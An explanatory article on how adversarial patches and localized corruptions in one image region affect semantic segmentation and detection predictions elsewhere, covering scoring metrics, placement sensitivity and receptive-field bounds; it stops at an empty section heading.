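# Spatial robustness of segmentation and detection networks: what a patch in one part of an image does to predictions elsewhere

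## Per-pixel prediction, image patches and the two meanings of spatial robustness

Spatial robustness is the degree to which a neural network's predictions hold when something corrupts part of the image. It matters most for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel, which engineers use in automated driving and robotics. For example, a car's camera might record a street with a poster on a wall at the right edge of the frame and empty road on the left. Someone replaces the poster with another of the same size, and the network now labels a stretch of the road as sidewalk, even though none of the road's pixels have changed.

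The scene is simpler than reality. In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) printed a poster designed to cause such errors and filmed it while moving closer. The parts of the image far from the poster kept their labels. Still, a poster can influence how most modern segmentation networks label the road, because they label each pixel partly from the rest of the image.

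### What the networks output, and how to score it

For an image of H × W pixels and N classes, a segmentation network computes N scores at each pixel and labels the pixel with the highest-scoring class. Cityscapes, the usual dataset for driving scenes, has 2,975 training images and 500 validation images of 1024 × 2048 pixels, so the network predicts about 2.1 million labels per image. Each error therefore has a location, which one can compare with the location of the disturbance. This comparison is not possible with an image classifier, which returns one label for the whole image.

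The simplest score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label. It can be misleadingly high on scenes where a few large classes dominate. Suppose that road covers 950 of 1,000 pixels and a pedestrian covers the other 50, and that the network labels everything as road. Pixel accuracy is 95%, even though the network missed the pedestrian entirely. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) penalizes this error more heavily. It is calculated by dividing the overlap of predicted and true area by their union for each class, then averaging over the classes. Road scores 0.95 and pedestrian scores 0, so the mean is 0.475. The two scores also differ widely on real data. In *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016) report a baseline network with 78.01% pixel accuracy and 37.23% mIoU on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes.

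So a robustness figure means little unless one knows which metric it is based on. Rossolini and colleagues measured damage mainly in mIoU. The main benchmark of spatial robustness, *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2025), uses pixel accuracy. A ten-point drop in mIoU is not equivalent to a ten-point drop in pixel accuracy.

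Object detectors instead output a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A one-pass detector (the YOLO family is the best known) divides the image into a coarse grid and predicts candidate boxes and class scores for every cell in a single run of the network. A later step removes low-confidence candidates and near-duplicates. The road surface gets no box. When a detector fails, it misses an object or reports one that isn't there, whereas a segmentation network mislabels a region of pixels. But a detector also computes an output at every position from pixels that may lie well outside the object, so a patch elsewhere in the image can affect its predictions too. The term "dense prediction" covers both kinds of network.

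### How the rest of the image reaches a pixel

A network that labelled each pixel from that pixel alone would be immune to the poster, but it would also be nearly useless. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier network that labelled a boat as a car because of its appearance. The boat was on a river, where cars are rarely found, but the network had no good way to use the river when choosing the label. Another of their examples is a pillow with the same colour and texture as the sheet beneath it. Information from elsewhere in the image that helps with such cases is called context, and designers have found several ways to supply it.

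Convolution, the basic operation, slides a small filter, typically a 3 × 3 grid of weights, over the image and computes a weighted sum of the neighbourhood at each position. With 3 × 3 filters, an output depends on 3 × 3 input pixels after one layer, 5 × 5 after two and 7 × 7 after three. An output's receptive field is the set of input pixels that can influence it, so a change outside that field cannot alter the output.

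Growth of two pixels per layer is slow. Classifiers speed it up by shrinking the image as it passes through the network, but shrinking destroys the fine detail that segmentation needs. Dilated convolution instead leaves gaps between the filter's weights. *Multi-Scale Context Aggregation by Dilated Convolutions* (Yu and Koltun, 2015) presents a module for dense prediction built on this method. If the gaps widen from layer to layer, the reach grows exponentially with depth, while each layer still has only nine weights per filter. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques Applied to Semantic Segmentation* (2017) describes three successive layers that reach 3 × 3, 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 pixels.

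Still, the theoretical receptive field overstates how much context a network uses. Zhao and colleagues point out that the receptive field of ResNet, a common backbone, is larger than the input image in theory, while earlier measurements found that the part with real influence is much smaller. Their remedy was pyramid pooling, in which the network averages its internal feature map over the whole image and over the cells of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 grids. It then stretches these averages back to the size of the map and attaches them to the local features at every position. On ADE20K, this raised mIoU from 37.23% to 41.68%.

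The whole-image average also lets every region of the picture affect every label. A small region has little effect, since a change that covers 2% of the feature map shifts the average by only one fiftieth of the change's mean size within that region. A small disturbance therefore has to drive internal values very high to do damage this way. This is consistent with Rossolini and colleagues' finding that the patches with the strongest effect also over-activated the network's internal features, though their networks had other ways to spread context across the image.

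Self-attention, the core of transformer networks such as SegFormer, removes the dilution. For each position, it compares the features there with those at the other positions, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average. Attention computes these weights from the image, whereas pooling fixes them in advance, so a distant region of modest size can receive a large weight if its content produces the right match. The weights can also shift away from a region full of noise. The mechanism alone does not determine whether attention makes a network more or less robust to local damage, and the answer may differ between noise and a deliberate attack.

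Context can also work against an attacker. According to *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026), segmentation models use neighbouring pixels and global relationships to smooth or correct local predictions, which weakens perturbations. The paper treats this as one of two main obstacles to a strong attack. Clean road around a damaged spot can help correct the spot's label through the same connection that carries the poster's influence to the road.

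### Natural corruption, bounded perturbations and patches

Natural corruption is image damage that nobody has aimed at the network, such as sensor noise, blur, snow, fog or glare. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) applied 19 kinds of it to whole images. The best variant of their main test network, DeepLabv3+, scored 78.6% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images. Averaged over several levels of severity, its score was 64.1% in synthetic fog and 14.9% under Gaussian noise. Damage to the whole image can therefore severely reduce accuracy without any attacker, but researchers cannot use such a test to measure how damage in one region affects predictions elsewhere, because it leaves no region clean.

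An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to cause errors. In the classic form, it covers the whole image and may alter each colour value by at most a small number, epsilon. The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent. It uses the network's gradients to find which direction to change each value to increase the prediction error, takes a small step in that direction, and cuts back any total change that exceeds epsilon. It repeats this process, often for dozens of steps.

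To confine the change to one region, multiply by a mask. Let x be the image, δ the perturbation, and M a mask equal to 1 inside the corrupted region and 0 outside it. The attacked image is then

x′ = (x + δ) · M + x · (1 − M), with every value of δ between −ε and +ε.

The attacker also chooses a fooling region F, the set of pixels that the attacker wants the network to mislabel. F need not overlap M, and an attack where the two don't overlap is an indirect attack. The street scene is an example, with the poster as M and the stretch of road as F.

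An adversarial patch can be plainly visible. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced part of the image with an optimised picture that could take any colours. When they printed one and laid it on a table beside a banana, a classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective at producing the "toaster" label. Their patch was also universal, meaning that they optimised its average effect over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. Brown and colleagues note that a universal patch must be considerably larger than a disturbance tailored to one image and one position.

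The literature uses "patch" for both things. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attack with "patches" of 100 × 100 and 200 × 200 pixels, computed separately for each image, that change each colour value by at most 16 or 32 steps on the 255-step scale. By the definitions above, these are localized perturbations. The patches of Rossolini and colleagues can take any colour, and most are universal. The team optimised each universal patch on 250 Cityscapes training images and tested it on all 500 validation images. "Patch" has two further meanings. In the benchmark, it also refers to random tiles of an image covered with snow or noise, and in work on vision transformers it refers to the small tiles into which the network cuts every input. *Evaluating Model Robustness to Patch Perturbations* proposes corrupting these input tiles.

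For one image and one region, the bounded kind is a weaker version of the unbounded kind. This ranking doesn't hold across papers, because a localized perturbation can change colours only slightly but is fitted to the exact image it is applied to, while a universal patch can use any colour but has to work on scenes that weren't used to make it. Either could be more effective against a given network.

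The two kinds of attack also serve different purposes. Rossolini and colleagues object that a purely digital perturbation requires control over the image inside the vehicle's computer, and an attacker with that much access has more effective options. This seems right as a point about threats. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues use the bounded attack for diagnosis, because it exposes weaknesses of the network that people cannot see in the picture, although at 32 steps out of 255 a careful viewer probably could see something. A large effect from a bounded perturbation is evidence about how the network passes information around, but only weak evidence about what a poster would do.

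### Two meanings of "spatial robustness"

A search for "spatial robustness" will first turn up papers on a different question, whether image classifiers give the same answer when the whole image is rotated or shifted slightly. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. For each image, it searched a grid of 775 combinations for one that caused an error. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10, a set of very small images, and from 76% to 31% on the much larger ImageNet. Later papers use the term in the same way. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) applies it to rotations and translations, and *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses "global spatial robustness" for a family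 of transformations that includes cropping and scaling.

In that sense, the content of the picture stays intact but moves. The poster involves the other sense, where everything stays in place and most pixels keep their exact values, but one region is corrupted. Doing well on one test gives little reason to expect a network to do well on the other. Engstrom and colleagues had already found that training a classifier to withstand small pixel changes did not make it withstand rotation.

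One of their findings may still apply to patches. Gradient-based search works well for pixel values, but it was poor at finding the worst rotation and shift because the error rose and fell irregularly, with many local maxima. Trying every point on the grid worked far better. A patch's position is also defined by a few coordinates, so a gradient search for the worst position could have the same problem.

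The second meaning grew out of work on patches, although Brown and colleagues predicted that the effect would not exist. They reasoned that a classifier must pick the single most salient item in an image, and that their toaster patch worked by being more salient than any real object. They therefore expected a segmentation or detection model to label the patch as a toaster, and the patch to "not … affect other portions of the image". This argument is sensible but leaves out context, and they tested only classifiers. By 2020 Nakka and Salzmann, whose work Rossolini and colleagues build on, had perturbed one area of a driving scene and changed the labels of objects elsewhere in it.

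Rossolini and colleagues at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa thought that earlier attacks had picked easy targets. Those studies applied digital perturbations to large networks with many context modules, which were too slow for use in a car. The group therefore attacked three networks fast enough for real-time use, ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, with patches pasted into Cityscapes images, billboards in the driving simulator CARLA, and the printed poster. On Cityscapes they scored only the pixels outside the patch, so that the patch's own area did not count as damage. They concluded that the effect was real but often stayed in the area around the patch, and that this raised further questions about the "spatial robustness" of such networks. They did not define the term, which appears in the abstract and again in the last lines of the paper as something for later work to investigate.

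Three years later the same laboratory took up the subject in a paper by Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues, with Rossolini as second author. They ask how much a corrupted region affects predictions, both inside it and in the rest of the image, and how well a network can use the clean part to make up for what the corruption has destroyed. Research on patches had not considered the second question, since predictions inside the attacked region are usually beyond recovery. Under a localized attack, they note, accuracy there falls to nearly zero in any network. The question becomes interesting when the corruption is natural, as when low sun washes out one corner of the frame. Their benchmark therefore tests 14 segmentation networks under both natural and adversarial corruption, with separate scores for the pixels inside and outside the corrupted region. *Pattern Recognition* received the manuscript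 in April 2025 and published it online that September, in a volume dated 2026.

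## How spatial robustness is defined and measured

Scoring a network separately inside and outside a corrupted region requires more definitions than scoring it on a whole image. The evaluator has to specify which pixels the corruption changes, which predictions an attacker is trying to change, and which predictions count towards the score. Two papers can report very different figures for much the same attack because they count different pixels.

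### The corrupted image and the fooling region

The earlier formula for a localized perturbation extends to any kind of corruption. Let c be a function that corrupts the whole image x, for example by adding synthetic snow. With the mask M, the network receives

x_M = c(x) · M + x · (1 − M),

which has snow where M is 1 and the original pixels where M is 0. M also determines the corruption ratio, which is the number of corrupted pixels divided by H × W.

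The formula omits the fooling mask F because F affects the image only through the attacker's objective. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) defines the two masks together. Its attack searches for a perturbation that lowers the network's confidence in its original label wherever F is 1 and keeps the original label wherever F is 0. In one indirect attack, where M · F = 0 at every pixel, Nakka and Salzmann altered only static parts of the street, such as road and buildings, and tried to make the network give the vehicles the label of the nearest background. Natural corruption has no F because there is no attacker to choose a target.

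The region used for scoring can differ from both masks. Nakka and Salzmann report damage inside F, whereas Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues score their attacks on every pixel outside M. Suppose F consists of the cars in a frame, which cover 10% of it and were labelled correctly before the attack. If a small patch elsewhere changes the labels of 90% of the car pixels and nothing else, the success rate inside F is 90%, but accuracy outside M falls by only about nine percentage points. Scores computed over different regions are therefore not directly comparable across papers.

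Results also depend on the attack's objective. Nakka and Salzmann found that more than 98% of labels outside F stayed the same, but their attack penalised changes there. We can therefore infer little from this figure about how far errors would spread without that penalty.

### Accuracy inside and outside the corrupted region

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues build their scores from one general formula. For each image, they compute

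K = Σ_i [pixel i has the right label] · P_i(M),

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. They then average K over the images and, if there are several, over the types of corruption. P_i(M) is the spatial importance function, which sets how much pixel i counts, given the mask. (The published formula applies the network to c(x), the fully corrupted image, but the definition makes sense only for the masked image x_M.)

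Two choices of P give the main scores, accuracy outside M and accuracy inside M. The first gives every clean pixel a weight of one divided by the number of clean pixels, and every corrupted pixel a weight of zero. The second swaps the roles of clean and corrupted pixels. Both scores run from 0 to 1 whatever the size of the region, so one can compare results for small and large patches.

Accuracy outside the corrupted region M shows whether the damage spreads. Pixels outside M are identical to those in the clean image, so any change in their predicted labels must come from the corruption inside M, through the network's use of context, and not from noise in the pixels themselves.

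Accuracy inside M is meant to show whether the network can recover what the corruption has hidden, but it is harder to interpret. Light snow leaves most of a car visible, so a network can label it correctly without using the surroundings. It can also guess from position alone, because the bottom of a dashcam frame is nearly always road. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts and colleagues (2016) tested a predictor that ignores the image and gives each pixel the label most common at that location in the training set. It reached roughly 10% mIoU. Its pixel accuracy was probably much higher, since large classes such as road are the easiest to guess this way. Isolating the use of context would require covering M completely and subtracting the accuracy that position alone can achieve.

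Raw accuracy also depends on how hard the region was to begin with. The relative corruption error (RCE) deals with this by comparing the network with itself on the same pixels:

RCE = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / clean accuracy.

A fall in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.60 gives an RCE of 0.25, meaning the network has lost a quarter of its correct labels. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues adapted the idea from image classification, where the reference accuracy may come from a different network, such as AlexNet.

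Accuracy with and without the patch should be measured on the same pixels, because otherwise the difference can reflect which pixels were left out. Suppose that a network gets 80% of an image's pixels right, and that a patch covers an easy tenth of the image, such as a stretch of road where the network was 98% right. Clean accuracy on the remaining pixels is 78%. If accuracy on those pixels is still 78% with the patch in place, the damage is zero, but comparing it with the whole-image figure would give a loss of two points.

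RCE should be reported with clean accuracy because it measures the drop relative to that accuracy. A network that falls from 0.90 to 0.72 has an RCE of 0.20, twice that of a network that falls from 0.60 to 0.54, yet it still labels far more pixels correctly. RCE also reflects only the net change in accuracy. If a patch makes 5% of the pixels newly wrong and corrects another 3%, accuracy drops by two points, although at least 8% of the labels have changed.

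Nakka and Salzmann avoid this cancellation by comparing the attacked prediction with the network's own clean prediction instead of the true labels. This measures how much the patch can change the output, which is arguably closer to what "robust" means. But it counts a corrected error as damage, and a network that makes the same wrong predictions with and without the patch gets a perfect score. For a driving system, comparing predictions with the true labels seems the better default, with the share of predicted labels that change as a useful second measure.

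### Why a classifier's robustness score does not carry over

A classifier gives each image one label, so the effect of a patch over a dataset is a single rate, the fraction of images whose label it changes. There is no separate accuracy to report for the area outside the patch.

Accuracy outside M depends on how many pixels there a segmentation network mislabels under attack, but not on where those pixels are or which classes are confused, though both matter. Errors on 2% of the pixels could form a thin fringe along the outlines of buildings or a solid block in the middle of the lane. That block could be road labeled as sidewalk, or a car labeled as road.

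Errors also occur at some distance from the patch. Nakka and Salzmann measured this on images of 512 × 1024 pixels by allowing changes only at least d pixels away from any moving object. Their attack on PSPNet, the pyramid-pooling network of Zhao and colleagues, made the network assign the wrong label they had chosen to 90% of the targeted pixels when d was 0, 60% when d was 100 and 23% when d was 150. For an older network that uses much less context, the rate fell from 64% at d = 0 to 2% at d = 50. Distant changes can therefore affect predictions, but some of the decline may be due to the attack having fewer pixels to alter as d grows, rather than to distance itself.

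Pixels under the patch need to be treated separately, because errors there can be mistaken for effects on the rest of the image. Suppose a network has 80% accuracy throughout the image and a patch covers a fifth of it. If every prediction under the patch becomes wrong and all others stay the same, accuracy over the whole image falls to 64%. That looks like a serious failure of spatial robustness, even though nothing outside the patch has changed. The correct label under a pasted poster is also unclear. The annotation still records the wall or car behind it, so a network that labelled the poster as a poster would be marked wrong. Most attack studies therefore exclude these pixels. For natural corruption, they are worth scoring, but separately from the rest of the image.

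The worst case is also harder to find when errors form a map. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, point out that an attacker has to flip 100,000 or more predictions at once, while an attack on a classifier has to flip only one. Accuracy under any given attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, and for segmentation the bound can be very loose. In one of their tests, which perturbed the whole image in ordinary photographs, the same network kept 56.6% pixel accuracy against an established attack and 28.1% against their own set of three attacks, with the same limit on pixel change.

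Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. Several networks that earlier papers had presented as robust scored nearly zero. A high score outside M may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a robust network. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues address this by counting a pixel as lost if any of several attacks from the same region changes its prediction, so their score need not describe any single attacked image.

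### Three quantities for stability under placement

Everything so far assumes one mask. A real poster or patch of glare could be anywhere, so we also need to know how the damage varies as M moves. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues compare two placements, the centre and one corner. For a larger number of placements, K, let e(p) be the RCE outside the patch at placement p, where p runs from 1 to K. It then helps to report three quantities.

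- Mean error is the average of e(p) over the K placements.
- Worst-placement error is the largest e(p).
- Position sensitivity is the largest e(p) minus the smallest.

A standard deviation could serve for position sensitivity too, but the range is easier to compare with the worst-placement error.

Suppose two imaginary networks are tested with a patch at each of nine placements on a 3 × 3 grid. For simplicity, both have a clean accuracy of 0.80 outside the patch at every placement. Adding the patch lowers network A's accuracy to 0.40 at every placement, while network B's falls to 0.76 at the eight outer placements and 0.48 at the centre.

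| | RCE, outer placements | RCE, centre | Mean error | Worst-placement error | Position sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Network B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The patch causes the same error in A wherever it is placed, and that error is larger than B's even at B's worst placement. Position sensitivity can therefore be low either because a network resists the patch at every position or because it fails at every position, and only the error itself distinguishes the two cases.

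B's figures show the opposite risk. A mean error of 0.09 seems mild, and a team that tested only the corners would report 0.05 and miss a placement that causes eight times as much error.

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues interpret a larger gap between centre and corner as a sign of more robustness to position, because the attack weakens once it leaves the centre. By that definition B is the more robust network, but A is more robust in the everyday sense of "stable". Both readings are defensible, so a statement that a network is "robust to patch position" is nearly useless unless it specifies which meaning is intended.

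The three quantities also depend on the choice of placements. The largest error on a grid of nine positions is only a lower bound on the largest error over all positions, so adding positions to the grid can raise the figure but never lower it. The mean depends on how often each position occurs. Weighting every part of the frame equally includes a good deal of sky, where a physical patch such as a poster would not appear. The benchmark applies natural corruptions to randomly chosen tiles, which estimates an average over positions. It places most attacks at the centre, on the argument that a patch there can influence the largest area in a convolutional network. The centre is a reasonable guess for the worst placement, but it has to be tested for each network. If the optimiser gets stuck at one position but not another, the first will look safer than it is.

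Averaging error over images before comparing placements can hide position sensitivity. Suppose that a patch on the left gives an error of 0.6 on one image and 0 on another, and that a patch on the right does the reverse. Averaged over the two images, the error is 0.3 on either side, so worst-placement error is 0.3 and position sensitivity is 0. Computed for each image separately, both are 0.6. Averaging first suits a poster that someone has to put up without knowing which scenes will contain it. Taking the worst placement for each image and then averaging measures how badly a network can fail in a particular scene.

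The worst result over several attacks is easy to compute for pixel accuracy but hard for mIoU, as Croce and colleagues found. The usual mIoU pools the pixel counts of all test images before dividing, so choosing a different attack for one image changes both the numerator and denominator for the whole dataset. Because finding the exact worst combination is infeasible, they start from the single attack with the lowest mIoU and go through the images in random order, switching attacks wherever that lowers the score, until a full round brings no improvement. Five to ten rounds are typically enough, but the result is a local optimum. The same difficulty arises when searching over placements instead of attacks, since nine placements and 500 images allow 9^500 combinations.

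### Small objects in pixel accuracy and mIoU

All of the scores above count pixels, but the objects that matter most on a street often cover few of them. In *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) show a Cityscapes image in which one car covers about 1,000 of roughly 2.1 million pixels. A network that missed this car entirely would lose about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. On an image of that size, network B's fall from 0.80 to 0.76, which looked almost harmless, amounts to roughly 80,000 more wrong pixels. Those pixels could be a strip of misplaced kerb or dozens of distant cars and pedestrians.

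Mean intersection over union gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, but each class's score still pools pixels across the dataset, so large objects count for more than small ones. Wang and colleagues point to a Cityscapes car whose side mirror covers about 2,000 pixels, twice as many as an entire distant car. If a network finds all 40,000 pixels of a nearby pedestrian and misses four distant ones of 1,000 pixels each, with no false alarms, the class's intersection over union is 40,000 / 44,000, or 0.91, even though the network missed four of the five people.

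Cordts and colleagues saw this problem when they released Cityscapes, and proposed a second metric for classes with countable objects. It weights each correct or missed pixel by the average object size in the class divided by the size of the object the pixel belongs to. The average size here is 8,800 pixels, so each of the five pedestrians counts for 8,800 after weighting, and the score is 0.20. When they halved the resolution of the true labels and scored the result as a prediction, the size-corrected score clearly dropped but the ordinary score hardly moved. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues still use plain pixel accuracy for all their spatial scores, and remark only that extending them to mIoU would need no significant changes.

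Attacks make the bias larger. Halmosi and colleagues calculated mIoU both in the usual way and image by image, which gives small objects more influence. For one network that Croce and colleagues had trained to withstand attacks, the usual mIoU was 72.1% on clean images and the image-by-image version was 74.1%. Under attack, they fell to 32.8% and 13.2%. Judging by the predicted masks, the gap arose because the attack erased small birds entirely but left a large bird more intact. These attacks perturbed the whole image, but the effect doesn't seem specific to them. A patch that erased every distant pedestrian and spared the nearby ones would also get a misleadingly high score on the usual mIoU.

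Image-wise scores can understate the effect of false objects. A class that is absent from an image has no meaningful score there, so Wang and colleagues skip it even if the network predicts it. If a patch makes the network predict a pedestrian on an empty road, the pedestrian score is unaffected and the road score drops only slightly. Since a false pedestrian may trigger emergency braking, tests of patches should count such false objects separately.

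Wang and colleagues also propose scoring a network only on the images where it does worst. This is like worst-placement error, but it takes the worst case over images instead of placements. On one dataset of everyday scenes, without any corruption, their 15 networks had class-averaged, image-level scores between 46% and 60%, but all 15 scored 0% on the worst 1% of images for each class.

mIoU gives every class equal weight, regardless of how dangerous errors in that class are. On Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, a drop of 0.40 in one class's IoU lowers mIoU by about 0.02, whether the class is person or sky.

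### Choosing importance weights

The spatial importance function can weight errors by how dangerous they are. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues use it only to separate the inside of M from the outside, but they note that it can be defined arbitrarily. Croce and colleagues provide one possible weighting in an upper limit on mIoU that they use as a target for attacks. For a class s with N_s pixels, of which the network gets TP_s right, intersection over union is TP_s divided by the sum of N_s and the number of pixels wrongly assigned to s, so it cannot exceed TP_s / N_s. Averaging this bound over the classes gives the limit on mIoU, which is a weighted pixel accuracy where each pixel of class s has a weight proportional to 1/N_s. Setting the weights to zero inside M and counting N_s only outside it gives a class-balanced score for spatial robustness.

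For a safety-weighted score, give each pixel a weight w_i that reflects how much an error there matters, and let

P_i(M) = w_i · (1 − M_i) / Σ_j w_j · (1 − M_j).

The earlier scene, with 950 road pixels and 50 pedestrian pixels, now has a patch elsewhere in the image. Under attack, one network mislabels 100 road pixels but no pedestrian pixels, while a second mislabels all 50 pedestrian pixels but no road pixels. Plain accuracy is 0.90 for the first and 0.95 for the second, so the network that misses the pedestrian scores higher. If a pedestrian pixel counts w times as much as a road pixel, the weighted errors total 100 and 50w, and the ranking reverses when w exceeds 2. The data do not determine whether w should be 2, 20 or 1,000.

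Leaving w at 1 is also a decision. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) make this point about how networks choose labels in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules in Semantic Segmentation*. Picking the most probable class at each pixel is the best rule if every confusion is equally costly, so anyone who uses it accepts that mistaking a person for road is no worse than mistaking a building for a tree. Plain pixel accuracy also counts these errors equally.

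Chan and colleagues replaced equal costs with a table that states the cost of predicting class k̂ when the true class is k, and had the network pick the label with the lowest expected cost. Only the ratios between the costs matter. One table put people and other traffic first, and another put the car's passengers first. They compared the tables using the same network and images. In the part of the image that is usually road, the network with equal costs found 95.0% of person pixels, and 89.9% of its person labels were correct. With the table that put people first, it found 99.8% of person pixels, but only 41.1% of its person labels were correct. With the passengers-first table, it found 70.1% of person pixels. Chan and colleagues chose their costs ad hoc and do not claim that either table is right, and they note that some schools of ethics reject weighing lives at all.

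Their trade-off shows a problem with simple pixel weights. If w is 100 in the scene above, a network that labels everything as pedestrian scores 0.84, because the 950 false pedestrian pixels carry so little weight. A patch that made a network label road as pedestrian could even raise the network's safety-weighted accuracy. Weights based on the true class alone cannot prevent this, since road labelled as sidewalk gets the same penalty as road labelled as person. One would need a table of penalties like that of Chan and colleagues, with the penalties summed over the pixels outside M.

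Such a table still leaves out location. A person in the car's lane matters more than one behind a fence, so the weights would need some estimate of where the car is going. The size-corrected metric of Cordts and colleagues also ignores distance, giving a pedestrian 80 metres away the same weight as one at the bumper. Plain pixel counts give nearer people more weight because they look bigger. This makes pixel counts a passable proxy for urgency, although they also give trucks more weight than children. Because the weights can reverse a ranking, a team should set them before running the test and publish the unweighted scores as well.

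## What can be proved about how far a patch reaches

The scores in the previous section depend on particular attacks and placements, so a stronger attack or an untested placement could do more damage. A proof covers every attack within stated limits. The simplest proof uses only the layout of the network to show that a patch cannot affect predictions beyond a certain distance. It gives strong guarantees for small convolutional networks but none for networks that use context from the whole image. Other proofs avoid this problem by changing how the network runs, for instance by masking parts of the image.

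### The receptive-field bound

Take a network built only from convolutions with stride 1, meaning that each filter moves one pixel at a time and the output keeps the size of the image. A 3 × 3 filter with dilation d reads the central pixel and eight others d steps away, so each layer lets an output depend on pixels d steps further out. These distances add up. After n layers, an output depends only on pixels within

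r = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

steps horizontally and vertically, and its receptive field is 2r + 1 pixels wide. Three layers with dilations of 1, 2 and 4 give r = 7 and a width of 15.

The same argument limits which outputs a patch can alter. If each output depends only on pixels within r steps, a changed pixel can alter only outputs within r steps of it. A patch of w × w pixels well inside the image can therefore alter an area of (w + 2r) × (w + 2r). For w = 100 and r = 7, this is 114 × 114, or 12,996 pixels, of which 2,996 lie outside the patch. The size of this area also depends on the patch's position, even though the network applies the same filters everywhere. In a corner, the image border cuts the area off on two sides, so the same patch can alter only 107 × 107 pixels, of which 1,449 lie outside it.

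A Cityscapes image has 2,087,152 pixels outside such a patch. Whatever its colours, the patch can lower this network's accuracy on those pixels by at most 0.14 percentage points if it is in the middle of the image, or 0.07 points if it is in a corner.

Fifteen pixels is too little context for a street scene, but a larger receptive field weakens the guarantee. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional segmentation network with a receptive field of 505 × 505 pixels, so r = 252. The table compares the two networks on a Cityscapes-sized image, ignoring the lower output resolution of the larger one.

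| Placement of a 100 × 100 patch | Clean pixels within reach, r = 7 | Clean pixels within reach, r = 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Well inside the image | 2,996 (0.14%) | 354,816 (17.0%) |
| Middle of an edge | 2,198 (0.11%) | 202,608 (9.7%) |
| Corner | 1,449 (0.07%) | 113,904 (5.5%) |

The gap between middle and corner grows too, from a factor of two to a factor of three.

Layers that shrink the image make the reach grow faster, because one step on a map of half the size covers two pixels of the original. In a frame 2,048 pixels wide, the bound allows a patch in the middle to reach every column once r is 974. For a patch in a corner, r must be 1,948.

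A single layer of global pooling or global self-attention makes the bound uninformative, because either layer lets every output depend on every pixel. The bound then allows the predictions at all 2,087,152 clean pixels to change, a limit that no network could exceed.

The bound depends only on which pixels are connected to an output, not on how strongly, so an empty bound doesn't mean that the network is fragile. A network that added a millionth of the global average to each score would have the same bound as one in which that average determined every label.

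### Why typical influence guarantees nothing

Luo and colleagues measured how strong these connections are. They computed the partial derivative of a central output with respect to each input pixel, which is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence is not negligible. (The term has a second meaning. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses it for all pixels that can possibly influence a unit, which is the theoretical field here.)

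Influence concentrates near the centre of the receptive field because central pixels have more paths to the output. In a one-dimensional network with three undilated layers, each with a filter of three equal weights, the output depends on seven pixels, which have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to it. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

With more layers, the path counts approach a Gaussian curve. For n layers of filters k pixels wide, Luo and colleagues derive a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12). With k = 3, a 24-layer network has a theoretical field 49 pixels wide and a standard deviation of 4 pixels, while a 96-layer network has a theoretical field 193 pixels wide and a standard deviation of 8 pixels. Quadrupling the depth roughly quadruples the theoretical field but only doubles the effective one.

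The derivation assumes linear layers with equal or random weights, but the pattern also appeared in trained networks. In the segmentation network with the 505 × 505 theoretical field, the effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and about 150 after. The trained network's effective field covers about 7% of the theoretical area.

A patch 200 pixels away could still change this network's prediction, even if pixels at that distance have little influence on average. In a purely linear network, a small average influence would largely rule this out, because the derivative is the same for every input and a pixel's influence is exactly its weight. Real networks contain nonlinear units such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so blocks some paths. Which paths are open depends on the image, so Luo and colleagues averaged over inputs. An attacker needs only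 one image region that opens the right paths, even if such regions are rare in ordinary photographs.

The derivative also describes small changes, whereas a patch can change a pixel from black to white. If each of 10,000 patch pixels has 1% of the central pixel's influence, together they have as much influence as 100 central pixels, and an optimiser can choose their colours so that the effects add up rather than cancel.

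The effective receptive field still helps predict where damage is likely. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues cite it to justify their centre and corner placements, and the table above supports that choice for convolutional networks.

### Hiding the patch wherever it is

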